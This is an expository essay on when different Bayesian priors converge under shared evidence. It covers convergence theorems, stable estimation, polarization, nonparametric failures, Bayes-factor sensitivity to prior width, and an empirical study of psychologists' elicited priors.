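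De Finetti relied on this answer in 1974, quoting Cornfield's view that science is objective in the sense that people with quite different priors reach essentially the same posteriors from enough data. De Finetti added that anyone who gives up the older idea of objectivity loses only an illusion. In his 1951 paper, he had concluded that because opinions draw closer as experience grows, it is often easy to find a decision rule that suits many people who started out in conflict.

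Whether 0.80 and 0.77 count as agreement depends on the question. After seeing the same thousand tosses, Anna thinks the probability that the coin's bias is above 0.8 is 0.49, while Clara thinks it is 0.014, so they would be willing to bet against each other on it.

### The convergence theorems

In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) considered a person who has a list of rival hypotheses, one of them true, and makes a long series of observations. Given any one hypothesis, the observations are independent and have the same distribution. If she gives every hypothesis a positive prior, and no two predict the same distribution, she can be very sure beforehand that a long enough series will bring her probability for the true hypothesis close to 1.

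The coin that is either fair or bent to land heads 80% of the time shows why. Each head multiplies the odds that it is bent by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4. If it is bent, 100 tosses will contain about 80 heads, which multiplies the odds by 1.6⁸⁰ × 0.4²⁰, or about 235 million. Someone who started with odds of one in a million that it is bent would end with odds of about 235 to 1. The prior enters the calculation only once, while every toss contributes another factor. The condition about different predictions is necessary too, as the case of Cecily and Algernon showed.

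In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about whether two people's probabilities for future events will converge as they see the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, explain it using the largest gap between the two people's probabilities for any event. The gap is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one is certain of something that the other is certain will not happen. The theorem applies if both see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question at issue, and the first person gives probability 0 to every event to which the second gives 0. The first person must then give probability 1 to the gap shrinking to 0.

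Anna and Clara satisfy this condition in both directions, because each spreads her prior over every bias between 0 and 1 without singling any out. Each is therefore sure that they will end up agreeing, even about whether the bias is above 0.8. Anna and Paul do not satisfy it. Paul is certain that heads will make up exactly half of an endless series of tosses, while Anna gives that and every other exact proportion a probability of zero. If the coin is fair, her forecasts for the next toss will approach his 0.5, but her probability that the proportion is exactly half will stay at 0 and his will stay at 1. For forecasts of the next toss, Porta Mana and colleagues use a milder condition, that two people who judge the tosses exchangeable leave open the same long-run frequencies.

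De Finetti could not simply use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because its proof relies on the addition rule for infinitely many mutually exclusive events, a rule he called untenable. Savage knew of no argument for the rule and preferred to assume it only where it was useful. Savage's own theorem does not need it, because it concerns a finite list of hypotheses and a large but finite number of observations.

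### Weighing a potato

People seldom have an endless series of observations. In a lecture published in 1962, Savage described a way to tell whether the prior matters after a single measurement. If you were holding a potato and needed to know its weight, you would struggle to draw your prior as a curve. But you might be confident that between 100 and 300 grams it changes by at most a few per cent across any ten grams, and that nowhere is it more than, say, 1,000 times as high as its lowest point in that range. You then weigh the potato on a balance whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one gram, and it reads 174.3 grams.

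Within five grams of the reading, your prior is nearly flat, so the shape of your posterior there comes almost entirely from the balance. Only about 6 parts in ten million of a bell curve lie more than five standard deviations from its centre. Even if your prior were 1,000 times higher at those distant weights than near the reading, your posterior probability for them would be at most about 6 in 10,000. So your posterior is nearly a bell curve around 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of one gram, whatever the rest of your prior looks like. Two people whose priors are bell curves centred on 150 and 250 grams, with standard deviations of 40 and 50 grams, would have best estimates of 174.28 and 174.33 grams.

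Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman developed this idea in 1963 under the name "stable estimation". Its advantage over the theorems is that a person can check its conditions for a particular measurement. The conditions fail if, for example, you weighed what is almost certainly the same potato yesterday, because your prior then has a sharp peak that today's reading will not overwhelm. They also fail for Clara, because her prior falls roughly a hundredfold across the range of biases supported by the thousand tosses, which lie within about 0.013 of 0.80.

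The same reasoning explains why flat default priors often work. Savage thought that a flat prior over all numbers does not describe anyone's opinion about a potato's weight, and that Jeffreys had presented a valuable approximation as an exact conclusion.

### How much evidence is enough

The convergence theorems put no upper limit on how much data agreement may require. If the frequency of heads stays at 0.8, Anna's and Clara's forecasts will come within 0.01 of each other after about 2,800 tosses. But a third person's prior might carry as much weight as a million earlier tosses, half of them heads. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, she would give the next head a probability of 0.5003, and she would need 29 million tosses to reach 0.79. She satisfies every condition that Anna and Clara do. For any amount of data, some coherent and open-minded prior would leave the forecast almost unchanged.

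*On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) establishes a common deadline for a more restricted group, people who throw a die to estimate the probability of each face. If they all give at least a certain minimum weight to every reasonable range of values, their posteriors will all concentrate near the observed frequencies within the same number of throws, whatever the sequence. But somebody still has to choose the minimum, and moderate permissivists found limits of that kind hard to justify.

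Bayes' theorem cannot raise a prior probability of zero. Paul still puts the probability of heads at 0.5 after 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, although he had given that result a probability of about 6 in 10⁸⁶. Rosa is worse off. She was sure that the first twenty tosses would include exactly ten heads, so when the eleventh head appeared, Bayes' theorem required her to divide by zero.

The size of a very small prior weight can matter almost as much as whether the weight is zero. Suppose Clara had given Anna's flat prior a weight of one in a million. Clara's own prior gave 800 heads in 1,000 a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, and Anna's gave it 1 in 1,001. The result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of Anna's prior by about 36 million, and Clara would say 0.80 instead of 0.77. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman 1986) proves more generally that small changes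 in a prior can change the posterior most when the data were much less probable under that prior than under the best-fitting hypothesis. Few people could say whether they had given another view a weight of one in a million, so Clara may not know whether her own prior leads to 0.77 or 0.80.

### When evidence drives people apart

Nielsen and Stewart show that shared evidence can also increase a disagreement. In their example, two polling experts give these probabilities of winning an election to four candidates:

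| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Suppose candidates 1 and 2 are competing for one party's nomination, and candidates 3 and 4 for the other's. One expert gives the first party a 0.42 probability of winning the election, and another expert gives it 0.58. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert lowers her probability to 0.33, because she thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and the other party its stronger one. The second expert, who thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of the four, raises the probability to 0.67.

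Evidence moves two people's probabilities in opposite directions exactly when one thinks it supports the hypothesis and the other thinks it counts against it. For the first expert, the news was 0.7 times as probable if that party was going to win as if it was going to lose. For the second, it was 1.4 times as probable. If they had agreed on how probable the news was in each case, it would have moved both of them in the same direction. Anna and Clara do agree in this way, since they use the same likelihood for every bias.

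Shared evidence can even make people disagree about something they had agreed on. Suppose a ticket pays if a fair coin lands heads and it rains tomorrow, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. One person thinks the probability of rain is 0.1 and another thinks it is 0.9, but both think the probability that the ticket pays is 1/2. Once they learn that the coin landed heads, the first person thinks that probability is 0.1 and the second thinks it is 0.9.

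In a 1979 psychology experiment, people for and against the death penalty read the same conflicting studies, and both sides became more confident in their views. Two psychologists concluded that no sound rule for handling evidence could lead to this. Nielsen and Stewart's examples refute that general claim, but the examples do not show that the people in the experiment reasoned well.

Nielsen and Stewart then ask what happens over an endless series if people satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition only in part. A fifth spectator, Dora, gives a probability of 1/2 to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly over all biases, so her opinion is an equal mixture of Paul's and Anna's. The gap between her and Paul starts at 0.5. Under Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, she must give a probability of 1/2 to ending in complete agreement with him and 1/2 to ending with a gap of 1, which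 rules out any lasting disagreement in between. If the coin is fair, the tosses will lead her to agree with Paul. Otherwise, she will become sure that the long-run frequency is not one half, while he remains sure that it is.

A defender of convergence could say that reasonable people do not assign zero to what others take seriously, but nobody can avoid all zeros when there are infinitely many possibilities, as Anna's probability for each exact bias shows. Nielsen and Stewart add that the condition is a poor measure of how similar two opinions are. If one person gives an event a probability of zero and another gives it one in a million, the second person fails the condition, while people who give it 0.01 and 0.99 can both pass.

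The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because being sure of future agreement is itself only an opinion. Nielsen and Stewart quote the American philosopher Clark Glymour, who made the same point about theorems on reaching the truth. Those theorems show that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it.

### Very large models

For a coin or an ordinary die, a Bayesian will find the true probabilities if her prior gives some weight to every small range around them. Diaconis and Freedman describe how this can fail for a die with infinitely many faces. In 1963 Freedman constructed an example in which the true distribution is that of the number of tosses a certain coin takes to first land heads, and the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of that distribution. Yet as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the distribution for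 a coin with a different bias. In one mathematical sense of "most", most combinations of a prior and a true distribution fail for such a die.

Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like that, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at one that a statistician had proposed for practical work. A person measures some quantity with an instrument whose errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but whose pattern is otherwise unknown. She puts a bell-curve prior on the quantity and a prior of a standard type on the pattern of errors. For some patterns with three peaks, her estimate keeps swinging between a value that is too high and one that is too low by the same amount, however many measurements she takes, even though the plain average of those measurements would converge on the true value.

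Such failures are compatible with the mathematician Joseph Doob's 1948 theorem that a person can be sure her own posterior will converge on the truth. They occur only for a set of possible truths to which her prior gives a total probability of zero. When there are only a few unknowns, she has ruled those truths out, but with infinitely many unknowns the set can include truths that she never meant to exclude and that other people consider likely.

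Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone who really holds a precise prior should use it and ignore these failures. They warn the much larger number of people who choose one of many suitable priors for convenience. In problems with many unknowns, they write, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." They expected the same problem in large finite samples, but had not proved it.

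Flat priors can do worse than other priors. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) studied predictions from an endless list of yes-or-no facts about each subject, without assuming how many of the facts matter. The estimates converge on the truth in every case with bell-curve priors, but usually fail to with flat ones.

### Testing for "no effect"

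The prior also keeps its influence on one simple question, however much data there is. Suppose a researcher gives a treatment to 100 people and measures each person's change. The average change is 0.196 standard deviations, which is 1.96 times its standard error (z = 1.96), so a conventional test just rejects "no effect" at the 5% level. Two statisticians want to know how strongly the data support "no effect" against "some effect". Each has a bell-curve prior, centred on zero, for the size of the effect if there is one. One prior has a standard deviation (τ) of 1, equal to that of the data, and the other has a τ of 10.

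The evidence ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. With n people it is

B = √(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ² / (1 + nτ²)]

B is about 1.5 for the narrower prior and about 15 for the wider one. If both statisticians started at even odds, they now give "no effect" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.94. But their best estimates of the effect's size, assuming there is one, are 0.194 and 0.196. The data have made the prior unimportant for estimating the size of the effect, but not for testing whether it exists.

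The reason is that the probability of the data under "some effect" is an average over all the effects that the prior allows. The wider prior gives most of its weight to effects of several standard deviations, which could hardly have produced an average of 0.196. It has only a tenth as much weight near 0.196, so it makes the data about ten times less probable. More data will not remove this factor of ten, but eventually nobody's conclusion depends on it. If the average is still 0.196 after 1,000 people, the odds that there is an effect are about 7 million to 1 for the statistician with the narrower prior and 700,000 to 1 for the other.

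A flat prior on the size of an effect would be infinitely wide, so a Bayesian test would favor "no effect" whatever the data were. Anyone running such a test must therefore choose a width, which amounts to an opinion about how large effects tend to be.

### Six psychologists and 1,710 tests

Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, measured how much such opinions matter in practice. They interviewed six researchers at the University of Amsterdam, two each from social psychology, cognitive neuroscience and developmental psychology. Each expert thought of a typical small-to-medium effect in their field and placed virtual chips on ten ranges of values to show how plausible each range was. Software fitted a curve to the chips, and the expert could adjust the curve. For differences between means, the curves were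 centred on values from 0.10 to 0.60 standard deviations.

Stefan and colleagues used these priors, along with a common default, to reanalyse 855 t-tests and 855 correlations from published psychology. For most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90% of the tests. The exception was a social psychologist who expected effects close to zero. This expert's agreement with the others fell as low as 77.5% for the correlations and 87.7% for the t-tests.

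The choice of prior made more difference to the strength of the evidence. If a Bayes factor of ten in either direction counts as strong, several pairs of priors agreed in 80% of tests or fewer, and one pair agreed in only 47%. But no two priors gave strong evidence for opposite hypotheses in the same test. When the Bayes factors differed greatly, they were usually all large. For a correlation of 0.3 among 260 people, for example, two experts' priors gave factors of 110,157 and 60,436 in favour of an effect, which turn even odds into probabilities of 0.999991 and 0.999983.

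The experts had less room to disagree than experts often do, because all six worked at one university and the interviewers had told them to assume that the effect existed, was positive and was small to medium. By contrast, the priors of the engineers in Berger's fuel-economy study almost never overlapped. Still, the results suggest that, in ordinary psychological research, reasonable differences about the size of an effect more often change how strong the evidence looks than which side it favours.

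### Agreement without a right prior

Where the conditions hold, convergence is a good answer to the worry that subjectivism leaves science to personal taste. But it does not give objective Bayesians the correct prior they want. After a million tosses, Anna's prior, Clara's and the one from Jeffreys's rule all lead to nearly the same forecast, so the agreement is no reason to think that any of them was the right one to start with. Convergence also doesn't settle the forecast for the eleventh toss, on which Anna and Clara still differ by 0.22.

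Agreement does not guarantee that people are right, either. Anna and Clara would come to agree about Putnam's alternating coin, but neither would learn its pattern. They agree because they both judge that the order of the tosses makes no difference, and the tosses cannot correct that judgement because neither of them has left it open to doubt.

Evidence therefore makes priors less important, sometimes enough that nobody needs to argue about them, but it does not make them objective in Jaynes's sense. De Finetti quoted with approval a passage in which the American statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace found that the choice of prior does not matter very much once a person is close to a distribution that "a fair body of data" suggests. That condition matters because someone with only ten tosses, or three patients, does not yet have a fair body of data.
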